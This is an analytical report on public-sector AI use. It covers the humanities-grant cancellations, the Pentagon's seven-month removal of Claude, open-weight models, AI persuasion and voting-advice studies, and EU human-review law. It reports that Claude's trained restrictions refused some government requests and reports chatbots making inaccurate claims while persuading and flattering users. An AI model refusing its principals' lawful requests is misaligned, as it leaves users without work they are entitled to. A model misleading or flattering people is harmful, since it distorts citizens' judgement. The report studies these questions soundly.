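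By law the decision belonged to the endowment's acting head, Michael McDonald. Nobody told him that a chatbot had written the rationales. On 1 April he emailed Fox that any grant whose rationale showed no link to DEI should continue, but added that the decision was DOGE's. Fox and his colleague rejected the advice. DOGE staff wrote the cancellation letters and typed McDonald's signature at the bottom, which the judge called "a fig leaf". This was a cruder failure of human oversight than automation bias, because the responsible official noticed bad reasoning and the people who had produced it overruled him.

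The judge ruled on 7 May 2026 that the cancellations were unconstitutional, because they punished disfavoured views and singled out projects by race, religion and sex. She also held that DOGE had no legal power to make them. She rejected the government's argument that ChatGPT was responsible for any discrimination in the labels, finding "no distinction to be drawn here between the Government and ChatGPT". DOGE had chosen the tool, written the question and adopted the answers, so the answers counted as the government's own.

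Other courts need not follow this reasoning, since it came from a trial court, but if they do, an agency that acts on an AI system's output will have to defend that output as if an official had written it. The ruling does not forbid agencies to use language models, and the same cancellations would have been unlawful without AI. Researchers at the University of California challenged grant cuts that agencies had made using keyword searches, and lower courts found that those cuts, too, probably violated the right to free speech. The Supreme Court later declined to hear the government's appeal, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court rejects case on Trump's bid to cut research grants*.

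The chatbot helped the plaintiffs in one respect, because its prompt and hundreds of its answers were saved in a spreadsheet. Officials rarely write down a discriminatory reason, and *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* (Ascher, 2026) calls such evidence extremely rare in constitutional cases. The plaintiffs nearly didn't get this evidence. The government first gave the court 27 documents, none of which mentioned ChatGPT, and produced about 3,700 more only after the judge ordered it to.

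DOGE took three weeks to get from its first meeting at the endowment to the mass cancellation, and the plaintiffs took 13 months to get a final ruling. AI can speed up the cancelling without doing much to speed up the legal challenge. Fox's spreadsheet held about 1,160 descriptions. At 20 minutes each, one person would have needed almost ten weeks to read the applications themselves.

Even the ruling did not require the endowment to pay immediately. Veltman (2026) reported in *NEH announces $41M in new grants* that it was still unclear in late July when the money would arrive. Katalin Balog, a philosopher at Rutgers University, says she had to take leave from teaching as a condition of her grant for 2025, but that year was over by the time she won.

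### Who has to prove what

Ramos and Stojmenova Duh argue that AI systems reverse the burden of proof, so that citizens must prove their innocence. This happened in Australia and the Netherlands, but AI did not require it in either country. The Australian department could have asked employers for fortnightly figures before it claimed a debt, and Dutch law could have limited repayment to the sum in doubt. Automation made the reversal easy, because a computer can send a thousand letters in the time one person takes to find a five-year-old payslip. Someone who cannot find the payslip may simply pay. In Arkansas and the grants case, people instead had to go to court to learn how the state had reached its decision.

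Warnings from inside failed because the people who saw the problems could not stop the schemes. The lawyers in Australia, the legal adviser in the Netherlands and McDonald in Washington all knew something was wrong, but their superiors, or DOGE in McDonald's case, wanted the scheme to go ahead. Robodebt was a budget measure, so admitting the error meant giving up the expected savings. New Zealand's welfare staff, who kept reporting the heating payment problem for months, were in a similar position. Better training in spotting AI errors would not have helped any of them much.

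### How long correction took

People outside the responsible agencies did most of the correcting. The table shows how long it took the government or a court to reject each scheme's central practice, measured both from the scheme's start and from the first prominent outside challenge.

| Scheme | From the start | From the first outside challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | 4 years 4 months | About 3 years |
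| Dutch childcare benefits | About 5 years | About 2 years |
| Arkansas home care | 2 years 4 months | 1 year 4 months |
| Humanities grants | 13 months | 12 months |

The Dutch period ends in October 2019, when the highest administrative court abandoned the all-or-nothing reading of the childcare benefits law, but many parents waited much longer for compensation. The Arkansas figure understates how long the correction took, because an emergency rule let the state keep using the formula after the judge had barred it.

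The two quickest corrections came in the only two cases where people soon sued together over the whole method. National associations of scholars and authors sued within six weeks of the cancellations. The Arkansas plaintiffs had little money, but they had legal aid lawyers and a single rule to challenge. Australian welfare claimants mostly fought one debt at a time, and each could win without changing anything for the next person. With only four cases, this may be a coincidence, but it fits the way courts work. A court hearing a challenge to one decision rules on that decision, so the office can lose and keep using the same method.

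A hopeful reader can point out that all four governments had to back down, even though each had far more power than the people it had harmed, and that an autocracy might have corrected none of these schemes. Judges ruled against the governments, reporters published what officials wanted to keep quiet, and a Dutch government fell. Australia's Royal Commission obtained over 958,000 documents and heard 115 witnesses, according to Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023).

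The less hopeful reading is that correction came after most of the damage and did the least for the people who were harmed most, since a refund does not restore a lost home or a year of missed care. The Royal Commission heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices. The four cases fit this reading better. Democratic institutions did work, but lawsuits and inquiries moved much more slowly than the software. The delay could have been shorter, however. The Australian government had legal advice against Robodebt before it sent the first letter, and an earlier ruling on the method itself could have spared several hundred thousand people. Later sections discuss legal duties of human review and ways to make challenges easier.

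Case histories like these cannot show how often public AI fails, because systems that work well do not prompt public inquiries and so leave little record. They may also make democracies look better at correcting errors than they are. A scheme becomes a famous case because somebody exposed it, and exposure is usually how correction begins. If other schemes are still making mistakes that nobody has noticed, they are missing from these histories.

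The systems in these cases were also easy to give up. Australia could end income averaging with an announcement, Arkansas had relied on nurses until 2016, and the humanities endowment had chosen its grants through expert panels for decades. The governments kept using bad methods by choice, and could stop once a court or a scandal changed their minds. A government that had dismissed its nurses, or built its work around one company's model, might lose a similar lawsuit and be unable to comply for a year.

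## The Pentagon's removal of Claude and the cost of leaving a supplier

In February 2026, the US Department of Defense decided to stop using Anthropic's Claude, after building some of its most sensitive work around the model. The department took about seven months to remove it and missed its own deadline by nearly five weeks. This is the best-documented attempt by a democratic state to leave an AI supplier, although much of the detail comes from anonymous officials and contractors.

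### Two limits and "all lawful purposes"

The Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) explains how the relationship with Anthropic broke down. US forces reportedly used Claude in the January 2026 operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic reportedly asked how the military was using its model, and officials began to worry that the company might try to restrict that use. The officials asked AI companies to allow their models to be used for "all lawful purposes".

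Anthropic refused to allow two uses of Claude. One was mass surveillance of Americans, particularly by analysing location records and financial data that the military buys commercially, according to the Brennan Center. The other was fully autonomous weapons, which choose targets and fire without human involvement. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said such weapons might be critical to national defence but that today's AI was not reliable enough to run them.

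Officials replied that both categories had large grey areas. They said they could not negotiate each use with a company or risk Claude unexpectedly blocking one, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, argued that federal law and Pentagon policy already barred both uses. In Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026), he says that people must to some extent trust their armed forces "to do the right thing".

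Michael seems to have been wrong about the weapons policy. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the Congressional Research Service explains that a commander can meet that requirement by deciding to deploy a weapon that then operates by itself. The Pentagon can also change the policy, as long as it tells Congress within 30 days. Congress has not passed a law on the department's use of AI models.

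The Pentagon said it would not let a supplier "insert itself into the chain of command". This is a serious argument in a democracy, because voters can replace a president but not Anthropic's executives. Anthropic accepts that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and says it has never objected to a particular operation. A company can normally refuse a sale without controlling the customer, who can buy elsewhere. But Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) reports that Claude was then the only model available on the military's classified systems. While that was true, Anthropic's terms of sale limited what the military could do with AI there. A law on surveillance and autonomous weapons would have had more democratic authority than either the company's terms or the department's own policy.

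### Seven months to leave

The Pentagon designated Anthropic a *supply-chain risk*, which allowed it to ban the company's products from its own systems and from contractors' work for the Pentagon. No American company had received this designation before.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 February | President Trump tells agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth sets a six-month phase-out |
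| 28 February | The US and Israel attack Iran |
| 3 March | Hegseth formally determines that Anthropic is a supply-chain risk |
| 6 March | A Pentagon memo orders the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days |
| 10 September | Michael says about 90% of the work has moved to other models |
| 25 September | A federal appeals court upholds the designation |
| 5 October | The Pentagon says it has stopped using Anthropic's products |

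The Pentagon memo covered systems for nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare. CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* reports that only the department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, could grant exemptions. To get one, a unit had to show that the work was critical to a mission, that no viable alternative existed and that it had a plan to reduce the risk. Contractors could keep using Claude for customers other than the Pentagon.

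The 180 days for removing Claude ended on 2 September. On 5 October, the Pentagon told the BBC that it had stopped using Claude. Several people familiar with the matter said staff had still been using it the week before for research, intelligence gathering and military operations against Iran, according to the BBC report republished by MyJoyOnline as *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*. The BBC could not establish why removal had taken so long. Exemptions may explain some of the delay.

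Even the October statement may have been too broad. On 20 November a CNBC interviewer asked Michael whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes his answer: "Not for sort of war activities, not for our supply chain activities". His answer leaves open whether some offices still use it for other things.

### What the courts said about a supplier's influence

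The Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two laws, and the courts ruled differently on each. In August a federal judge in California set aside one designation because that law applies only to an "adversary" who sabotages or subverts a system. The other law refers to "any person", and the appeals court in Washington upheld that designation by two votes to one. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) explains that the majority thought a supplier could "manipulate" a product without a bad motive, by training it to refuse certain tasks.

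The D.C. Circuit majority had some evidence for its concern, noting in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) that Claude's restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. But Anthropic later resolved those refusals, and the government dropped its claim that the company could alter the government version of Claude after deployment, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) points out. The court thought it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could supply updates.

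This kind of influence makes AI different from most things a government buys. A department can keep its data, hold its own encryption keys and run a model on its own network, but the supplier will still have shaped which requests the model refuses. This is true even of suppliers that never publish their limits. In her dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson objected that contractors must now accept the secretary's demands or risk being labelled a national security threat. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, she thought Congress had meant to stop sabotage by foreign adversaries, not to punish a US company for openly building in safety restrictions. If she is right, the ruling could lead suppliers to keep quiet about their restrictions, which would make their products harder to check. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the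 case.

### Why leaving was hard

Much of the difficulty came from Maven, the Pentagon's main platform for organising intelligence, which the software company Palantir runs. Analysts use Maven to search satellite images and drone footage, and used Claude and other language models with that data for tasks such as identifying possible targets. Palantir had used Claude Code to build many of Maven's prompts and *workflows* (series of automated tasks). According to a Reuters report in Military Times, the company would have to replace Claude with another model and rebuild parts of its software. Developers elsewhere in the Pentagon faced losing agents they had built to sift through large amounts of data.

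A new model also has to pass security checks before it can run on a military network. Joe Saunders, whose company RunSafe Security works for the government, told Reuters that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. The whole move took about seven months. His estimate may have been too high, but the Pentagon also had a head start because it had approved xAI's model for classified use in the same week that it broke with Anthropic. OpenAI announced a deal for classified work within hours of the break.

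Many users did not want to give up Claude. One contractor told Reuters that it was "the best", whereas xAI's Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Some staff deliberately delayed replacing Claude. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to do the same, betting that the government and Anthropic would settle before the deadline. An office that expects its old supplier back has little reason to rebuild its work properly around a new one.

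By September, Michael was reporting that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster. He was a senior official defending the change, so he had reason to say it was going well, but the claim is plausible because models improve quickly. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, Vincent (2026) also quotes an official who pays for Claude at home and does in 20 minutes with it what takes four hours on government systems. The official blamed the limits of the Pentagon's general AI platform, where staff could not build agents or connect the AI to their email. Users may therefore miss the tools around a model as much as the model itself.

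Michael said that Maven had moved "months ago". The BBC's sources name Maven as one of the main ways staff used Claude. Lauren Kahn, a former defence official, told the BBC that Claude was difficult to remove quickly because it was deeply integrated into Maven. Maven could have moved before the rest, but outsiders cannot check either account.

### How the Pentagon does on the four tests

The Pentagon did best on the third test, replacing a supplier. In February it would have failed, and a senior official conceded to Axios that replacing Claude would be massively disruptive. By the autumn it had several models on its classified systems, and Michael called the earlier reliance on one a mistake. The next change should be easier. But seven months of disruption, rebuilt software and lost productivity is a heavy burden, and few public bodies have the Pentagon's advantages. Three large rivals wanted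 its business, and Anthropic offered to help with a smooth transition. A county that rents a benefits tool from a struggling company might have no other supplier competing for its business and no help with the switch.

The argument over limits continued after the Pentagon changed supplier. OpenAI accepted the "any lawful purposes" clause, but its agreement reportedly restricts mass domestic surveillance and bars its models from directing fully autonomous weapons. The contract is not public, as experts at the University of Oxford note, so voters cannot compare it with what Anthropic wanted. If leading suppliers insist on similar terms, having several protects the Pentagon better against one company collapsing than against all of them refusing the same use.

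It is much harder to say whether the Pentagon would notice a serious error. Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral, told CBS News in March that the military was processing roughly a thousand potential targets a day in Iran and striking most of them, with a person still involved. That is about one every 86 seconds around the clock, so the quality of the checks depends heavily on how many people share them. Scientific American points out that each model fails in its own way. So analysts who had learned where Claude tended to go wrong had to start again with its replacements. In the longer run, having several models could help because analysts can compare their answers.

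The episode reveals least about whether the Pentagon could decide adequately without AI. An official told Reuters that staff were using tools such as Microsoft Excel to search large datasets by hand, which they had once asked Claude to do. Staff could therefore still do at least some simpler tasks without AI, though the official considered the change wasteful. Most of the important work moved to other AI models. A department can become more dependent on AI even as it becomes less dependent on any one supplier. At a defence conference in September, another official described telling staff not to bring in any work that they had not run through AI at least once.

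Removing Claude does not by itself reverse past decisions. The Pentagon could correct an intelligence brief that rested on a mistake by Claude if its records showed which briefs had used it, but it cannot undo an air strike.

### When another government can cut the supply

The Pentagon chose to stop using Claude and gave itself six months to do so. European users of Anthropic's newest models had no such choice when they lost access on 12 June 2026. The US government, citing national security, had ordered the company to block foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably separate users by nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone, according to Techzine's *EU investigates control directive of Anthropic AI models*. Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days, according to t3n's *Wenn die USA den Schalter umlegen* (2026).

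The imaginary office from earlier settles 1,000 claims a day, with AI doing 30% of the work and no staff left to take it back. Over nineteen days, about 13 of them working days, it would have built up a backlog of roughly 3,900 claims. It could have avoided most of that by switching to an older Claude model, since those stayed available, but a broader order would have removed that option.

Europeans had already had a smaller warning. In February 2025 President Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague. In May the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email account and that he had moved to a Swiss provider. Microsoft says it never suspended its services to the court and was in contact with the court throughout the process that led to Khan's disconnection. The accounts differ over who was responsible,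 but in both Khan lost his email after the US government sanctioned him. The court later chose to replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source package from Germany.

Email is much easier to replace than a language model. Providers follow common standards, so Khan could send the same message from his new account. An office that changes its model may get different answers to the same questions, so it has to test the answers again.

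The European Commission said the June shutdown showed why Europe needed more "technological sovereignty". Its proposed Cloud and AI Development Act aims to keep access to strategically important AI from depending on the discretion of foreign states, according to Solicitors Journal's *What Anthropic's model shutdown means for AI law and contracts* (2026).

Researchers disagree about how to achieve this. In The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*, Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich calls for joint European investment modelled on the aircraft maker Airbus. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute doubts that Europe could match the best American models. He would secure access through contracts tied to investment in data centres and backed by credible trade threats. Access would depend largely on those threats, because Anthropic shut its models down on its government's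 orders, and a promise to a European customer would not have changed those orders. Thorsten Holz of the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy wants to be able to keep using critical technology during a conflict between states, a more modest aim than self-sufficiency.

### What open-weight models solve

A government can protect itself from a shutdown by running an *open-weight model* on its own computers. The developer of such a model publishes its weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model responds. Once an office has a copy, the developer cannot switch it off, raise its price or change it. The imaginary claims office would have kept working through June if it had run an open-weight model on its own servers.

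Open weights also address the Pentagon's complaint about limits that a supplier trains into a model, because the government can try to remove those limits with further training. Citizens may not welcome that, since they must rely entirely on the law and on officials to prevent abuse if the supplier no longer has any say over surveillance.

Running a capable model takes a lot of hardware, often a data centre's worth. A government that lacks the computers can rent them, but renting from an American company may only move its dependence from the model to the machines. Jonas Geiping of the ELLIS Institute Tübingen says that Europe lacks both large data centres and enough power generation. Smaller models need less hardware, and may be good enough for sorting letters even if they aren't for analysing intelligence.

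A downloaded model will keep working for years, but it will also become outdated as better models appear, and it won't have information about a new benefits law unless somebody retrains it or gives it the text. Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen warns against counting on companies to keep publishing their weights, so he wants Europe to have several providers of its own. Two of the best-known open-weight families, DeepSeek and Qwen, come from Chinese companies. Running them locally prevents their developers from cutting off access, but a government still has to test how their training affects what their answers include or omit.

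Open weights would have made only part of the Pentagon's move easier. Palantir would still have had to rebuild Maven's workflows to change models, and analysts would still have had to learn how the new model failed. Owning a model also doesn't preserve the ability to work without it. The claims office could run its own model indefinitely, but if it has let 30 caseworkers go and the model starts misreading payslips, the office will still need people who can read them.

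## What surveys and trials show about citizens' own judgement

An office that keeps staff who can read payslips still needs a reason to listen to them. In Australia and the Netherlands, much of the pressure to listen came from journalists, lawyers and members of parliament, and governments took it seriously partly because voters could remove them. For this to work, voters need their own idea of what a fair decision looks like and some way to find out whether they are getting one, but they don't need to understand the software. If most voters relied on the ministry's language model for both, elections would be a weak check on that model, much as an AI checker is weak when it shares the faults of the system it checks.

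### What people would hand over

The Collective Intelligence Project runs the Global Dialogues, online sessions in which people answer questions about AI and vote on one another's ideas. The ninth round had 1,103 participants in 69 countries. Only 3.7% said they would most like an AI to make community decisions on their behalf, while 49.7% preferred an AI that helps them understand the issues while they decide. Dislike of machines can't be the whole reason, because only 8.4% wanted another human to decide for them. For decisions about spending local taxes, more people wanted help from AI (47.8%) than from humans (28.0%).

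Yet 36.6% agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than elected representatives, about ten times the share who wanted it to decide. Many people apparently accept Estlund's point that knowing better does not put anyone in charge. But the gap is also wider because of how the questions were asked. Agreeing with a single statement is an easy way to complain about politicians. The other question offered several arrangements, so people who would tolerate rule by AI but preferred to decide for themselves with its help chose that option instead. The 3.7% therefore shows how few people have AI rule as their first choice, and is little guide to how many would object to it.

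Citizens' views also depend on the stakes. Even assuming that AI decides more accurately than humans, 70.6% of respondents said it should never set a criminal sentence. A smaller majority, 65.8%, said it should never decide the rules everyone lives under, which leaves about a third who did not rule out AI lawmaking.

The project recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Two-thirds were under 35, and the project says this was not a representative poll. People who do paid surveys online are probably more at ease with AI than most people, so the sample is unlikely to explain why so few wanted AI to decide. *Is it ok for politicians to use AI?* describes a survey in Britain and Japan with similar results. People were open to members of parliament using AI as a tool but strongly resisted handing decisions to it.

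### How wording changes the trust figures

In an earlier round, in May 2025, about 1,050 people rated chatbots and politicians separately. Tech and Social Cohesion's *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders* reports that 58% trusted their chatbot to act in their best interests and 28% trusted elected officials to do so. The Collective Intelligence Project's *How the World Lives with AI*, which covers all of 2025, makes the stronger claim that 58% of people trust chatbots *more than* elected representatives.

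The separate ratings do not support that. The share who trust only their chatbot could be anywhere from 30%, if everyone who trusts officials also trusts their chatbot, to 58%, if nobody trusts both. Some of those who trust both may trust officials more.

Answers also depend on the standard people have in mind. Neblo (2025) told Congress that just 14% of Americans in his survey trust it to do what is right most of the time. This is half the figure for elected officials in the Global Dialogues, but "most of the time" is a demanding test, and the survey covered one institution in one country. The Collective Intelligence Project reports that 55% trust AI chatbots but only about 34% trust AI companies. The project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI* shows that people judged chatbots on whether they act in people's best interests and companies on whether they do what is right. That difference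 may explain some of the gap, but the rest is odd, since companies decide how their chatbots behave.

None of these questions is about AI in government. Someone may trust a chatbot because it helped them with a difficult letter, but that doesn't justify letting it stop a neighbour's benefits.

### Whether human involvement makes decisions more acceptable

*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, describes a 2020 experiment in Germany by Starke and Lünich. Participants considered AI less legitimate than human decision-makers, but more legitimate when it supported officials than when it replaced them. They consistently rejected decisions made entirely by AI. A 2023 experiment in Belgium suggested that more human involvement and a way to appeal could improve people's views.

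These experiments measure how legitimate a decision seems, which a government can improve with little effort. A claimant may feel better about a ruling after hearing that an official approved it, even if the official signed it without reading the file. McDonald's typed signature on the humanities letters likewise served to make those decisions seem legitimate.

People may also accept a decision more readily if they understand who wanted it. Fulay (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, tested a system in which an AI interviews people about their experiences of a policy issue, and a display shows these experiences alongside predicted support for each policy. In a randomised experiment with 181 people, using the display raised perceived legitimacy, trust and understanding of others, even though everyone saw decisions that went against their own preferences. This is encouraging for the family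 that loses out under Budget B, provided they can still campaign for Budget A. But a government could also use such a display to calm people who have good reason to object.

### The Habermas Machine

In the ninth round of the Global Dialogues, 38.0% said AI should help find common ground whenever it might be useful, but only 13.5% would make that common ground the basis for new policy. The best-known tool of this kind is the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it in experiments with 5,734 people in Britain. A group, usually of five, spends about 15 minutes on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16:

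1. Each member privately writes a short opinion.
2. One language model drafts many possible group statements. Another predicts how each member would rank them, and the system holds a simulated election with those predictions as the votes.
3. Members rank the statements they are shown and write criticisms of the winner.
4. The machine drafts new statements in response, and members rank those.
5. Members choose between the original winner and the revised one.

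To compare the machine with people, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and made one member of each the mediator, who was trained and promised a bonus for writing statements the group preferred. The other members preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the mediator's 44%. The margin is modest, and professional mediators might have done better than these amateurs. The machine's more practical advantage is that it writes a statement in seconds.

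Agreement within groups, measured as the share of members on one side of a question minus the share on the other, also rose by about eight percentage points on average. In a group of five, one person switching sides changes this measure by 40 points, so the average rise is equivalent to one person switching in one of every five groups. Agreement did not rise in groups whose members only read and rated one another's opinions. However, an exploratory analysis found a similar convergence when the human mediator's statement had won, so the procedure may matter more than the AI.

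The researchers then ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people who matched the British population on characteristics such as age and ethnicity. Over three one-hour sessions, support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, while views on Brexit did not change. Tessler and colleagues found no sign that a slant in the machine's statements caused such shifts. But every group used the machine, so the assembly cannot show what the same people would have concluded by talking without it. The assembly also left out the expert testimony that citizens' assemblies normally include. The machine does not check facts, so five people who share a mistaken belief about asylum law could end up with a well-written statement of it.

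### What the machine takes over

With the Habermas Machine, people still supply the opinions, object to the drafts and choose the winner, but the AI writes the compromise and selects which drafts they see. In an ordinary discussion, somebody who wants to lower the voting age has to find out what her opponents fear and offer them something, whereas with the Habermas Machine she never speaks to them. *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, argues that AI should instead strengthen the human and relational side of deliberation. Tessler and colleagues accept that their method may lose the chance to build relationships.

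The machine's statements gave minority opinions at least proportionate weight, despite a common worry that AI summaries will drown out minorities. These opinions, held by 29% of members on average, had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in those revised after members' criticism. Ordinary language models may do worse. *Position* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026) cites research in which such models' summaries systematically under-represented minority views.

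In a follow-up essay, *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, researchers behind the machine warn that it may predict preferences less accurately for people who write in non-standard English. Those people's votes in the simulated election would then be less accurate without their knowing it. The researchers also note that a different rule for combining the rankings could give minorities more weight. This flexibility is useful, but whoever configures the machine has to make a political decision about how much weight a minority should get.

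### How far a chatbot can change political opinions

A model that can write a statement five people will accept might also be able to persuade them to accept what somebody else wants. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models, and rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after. Tailoring the arguments to the person, which many people fear most, added less than one point on average. Telling the model to pack its case with facts and evidence worked much better.

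The researchers estimated that 16% of the models' factual claims were inaccurate on average, rising to about 30% in the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions. Telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive, so the errors seem to be a by-product of making more claims. The researchers also trained a small open-weight model to choose persuasive replies, and it roughly matched a much larger commercial one, so a campaign could get around the big AI companies' safeguards by training its own model.

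A second study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI with skilled people, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had paid time to prepare and could win cash prizes. They shifted opinions 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did, and AI shifted opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Participants were largely unable to spot falsehoods. The share of their partner's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation with whether they thought the partner had made things up.

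When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 on a scale of agreement, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The scale does not measure how many votes would change. *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary in *Nature*, describes experiments closer to an election, in which more than 2,300 Americans chatted with a model that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. About a third of the initial shift remained weeks later, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions*.

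Participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 study were paid, and a typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. Few voters would talk to a party's chatbot for that long, but they already talk to general assistants. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that looking for information, writing and handling documents made up 89.5% of what users asked for in real political conversations. Nobody had told those assistants to persuade, but supplying information was also the most persuasive technique in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, so a slant in an everyday assistant could influence people who never meant to discuss their vote. Hackenburg and colleagues add that if every party used the same few models, the developers would gain power by deciding which positions those models will argue for.

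### Asking a chatbot how to vote

Some people ask AI chatbots directly for political advice. Before the Dutch election of October 2025, the country's data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, compared four well-known chatbots with two established online voting aids. Its *AP warns* (2025) reports that the chatbots put one of the same two parties first in over 56% of cases, and that one chatbot did so in more than 80%. These parties were the far-right PVV (30%) and the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA (25%), according to Dutch News' *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025). Other parties hardly ever came first, even when a voter's positions matched theirs perfectly, according to the University of Amsterdam's *Don't ask AI for election advice* (2025).

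The authority did not think anyone had biased the chatbots deliberately, and newer models may do better. But voters would find this kind of error hard to notice, because a moderate conservative who is advised to vote for the PVV still gets a right-wing party and plausible reasons for choosing it.

A chatbot built for the purpose might help more. In *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025), people who tried one gave a median rating of 5 out of 7 to the statement that they understood the political landscape better. However, they were judging their own learning, and those who already liked AI reported learning the most. Such judgements can be wrong, as in the experiment on everyday decisions, where some people called a misleading adviser helpful.

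### Helping people reason or doing it for them

The economist Lionel Page (2026), in *AI and democracy*, expects AI agents to let ordinary people check politicians' claims against the evidence and their earlier statements, which now takes time and expertise. Since 2016 a Brazilian project has used software named Rosie to flag suspicious expense claims by members of parliament. Page also cites an experiment with about 3,000 people in which using AI to research political questions improved their knowledge and their ability to tell true from false about as much as an ordinary internet search did.

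Enríquez and colleagues also favour AI in public debate, but they fear that people who let a model form their opinions will reason less well for themselves. They argue that the benefits of deliberation come from taking part in it, so an AI that produced agreement without discussion would not provide them. Altman (2026), in *The AI Democracy Dilemma*, imagines a campaign that uses AI to draft a referendum proposal, gather the signatures and flood the debate with invented supporters, even though every voter could still vote freely at the end.

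The two sides are partly talking about different uses. Someone who asks AI whether a minister's figure is right has already decided what to question and can look up the answer, while someone who asks which party to support is handing over much more of their judgement. Between these uses, there is also a risk that a chatbot will simply agree with its user. In the 2025 Global Dialogues, 44.5% of respondents said they felt more certain of their beliefs after talking to AI, and only 4.8% felt less certain. Those who felt more certain may have learned something, or may have liked being told they were right.

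### Designs that leave the judgement to people

Enríquez and colleagues prefer AI that finds agreement in what people have already said over AI that writes the agreement for them, as the Habermas Machine does. They cite an experiment in which showing people an accurate picture of what others thought increased consensus across party lines.

Some tools help people express their own views. In *AI Chat Assistants can Improve Conversations about Divisive Topics* (2023), people exchanged messages with someone who disagreed with them, while an assistant suggested rewordings that they could accept, edit or ignore. The conversations improved, and Enríquez and colleagues note that people's views on policy did not shift. In an experiment by Enríquez, a chatbot asked people to set out the arguments for their own position and added no information of its own. Their views became less extreme, and they felt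 as in control as other participants. Feeling in control is weak evidence of independence, since the analysts in the Anthropic experiment also thought their recommendations were mostly their own.

Another promising result comes from a test in the debating study that was designed to explain the AI's advantage. When the researchers limited the AI to a human debater's speed and message length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and was no more persuasive than debaters who had practised against it. A public voting adviser could adopt such a limit and accept telling people less, but a party that wanted to win would have no reason to do so.

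Enríquez and colleagues also recommend offering several options, because a single recommendation anchors people's later thinking. They cite no test of this. Offering several options would probably help, but whoever draws up the list would still have a lot of influence. A voter who reads good cases for Budgets A and B, for example, may never hear of Budget C. Researchers could test the idea by giving some people one recommendation and others the best case for each option, and choosing at random which option the AI favours. If that random choice affected people's decisions almost as much in the second group as in the first, offering several options would have done little to reduce the AI's influence.

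## Rules requiring human review and whether they work

A Nevada claimant cannot opt out of the AI tool that drafts the ruling on her appeal. To protect people in her position, lawmakers usually require an official to review what the software recommends. The European Union has done this in two laws, and several US states have rules for their own agencies.

### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them to a similar degree. Exceptions apply when a contract makes the decision necessary, when the person gives explicit consent, or when EU or national law authorises the decision. The last exception matters most to governments. Such a law must at least let people ask for a human to step in, give their side and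 challenge the result.

An agency could try to avoid Article 22 by having somebody sign each decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union made this harder in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the SCHUFA case. A woman in Germany was refused a loan after SCHUFA, a credit agency, gave her a poor score. SCHUFA refused to disclose the factors it had used, citing trade secrecy, and argued that its customers made the actual decisions. The court held that a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case said that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low.

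The court was worried about a gap in the law. If the bank alone counted as having made a decision, SCHUFA would not have had to explain the score, and the bank could not have explained it because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

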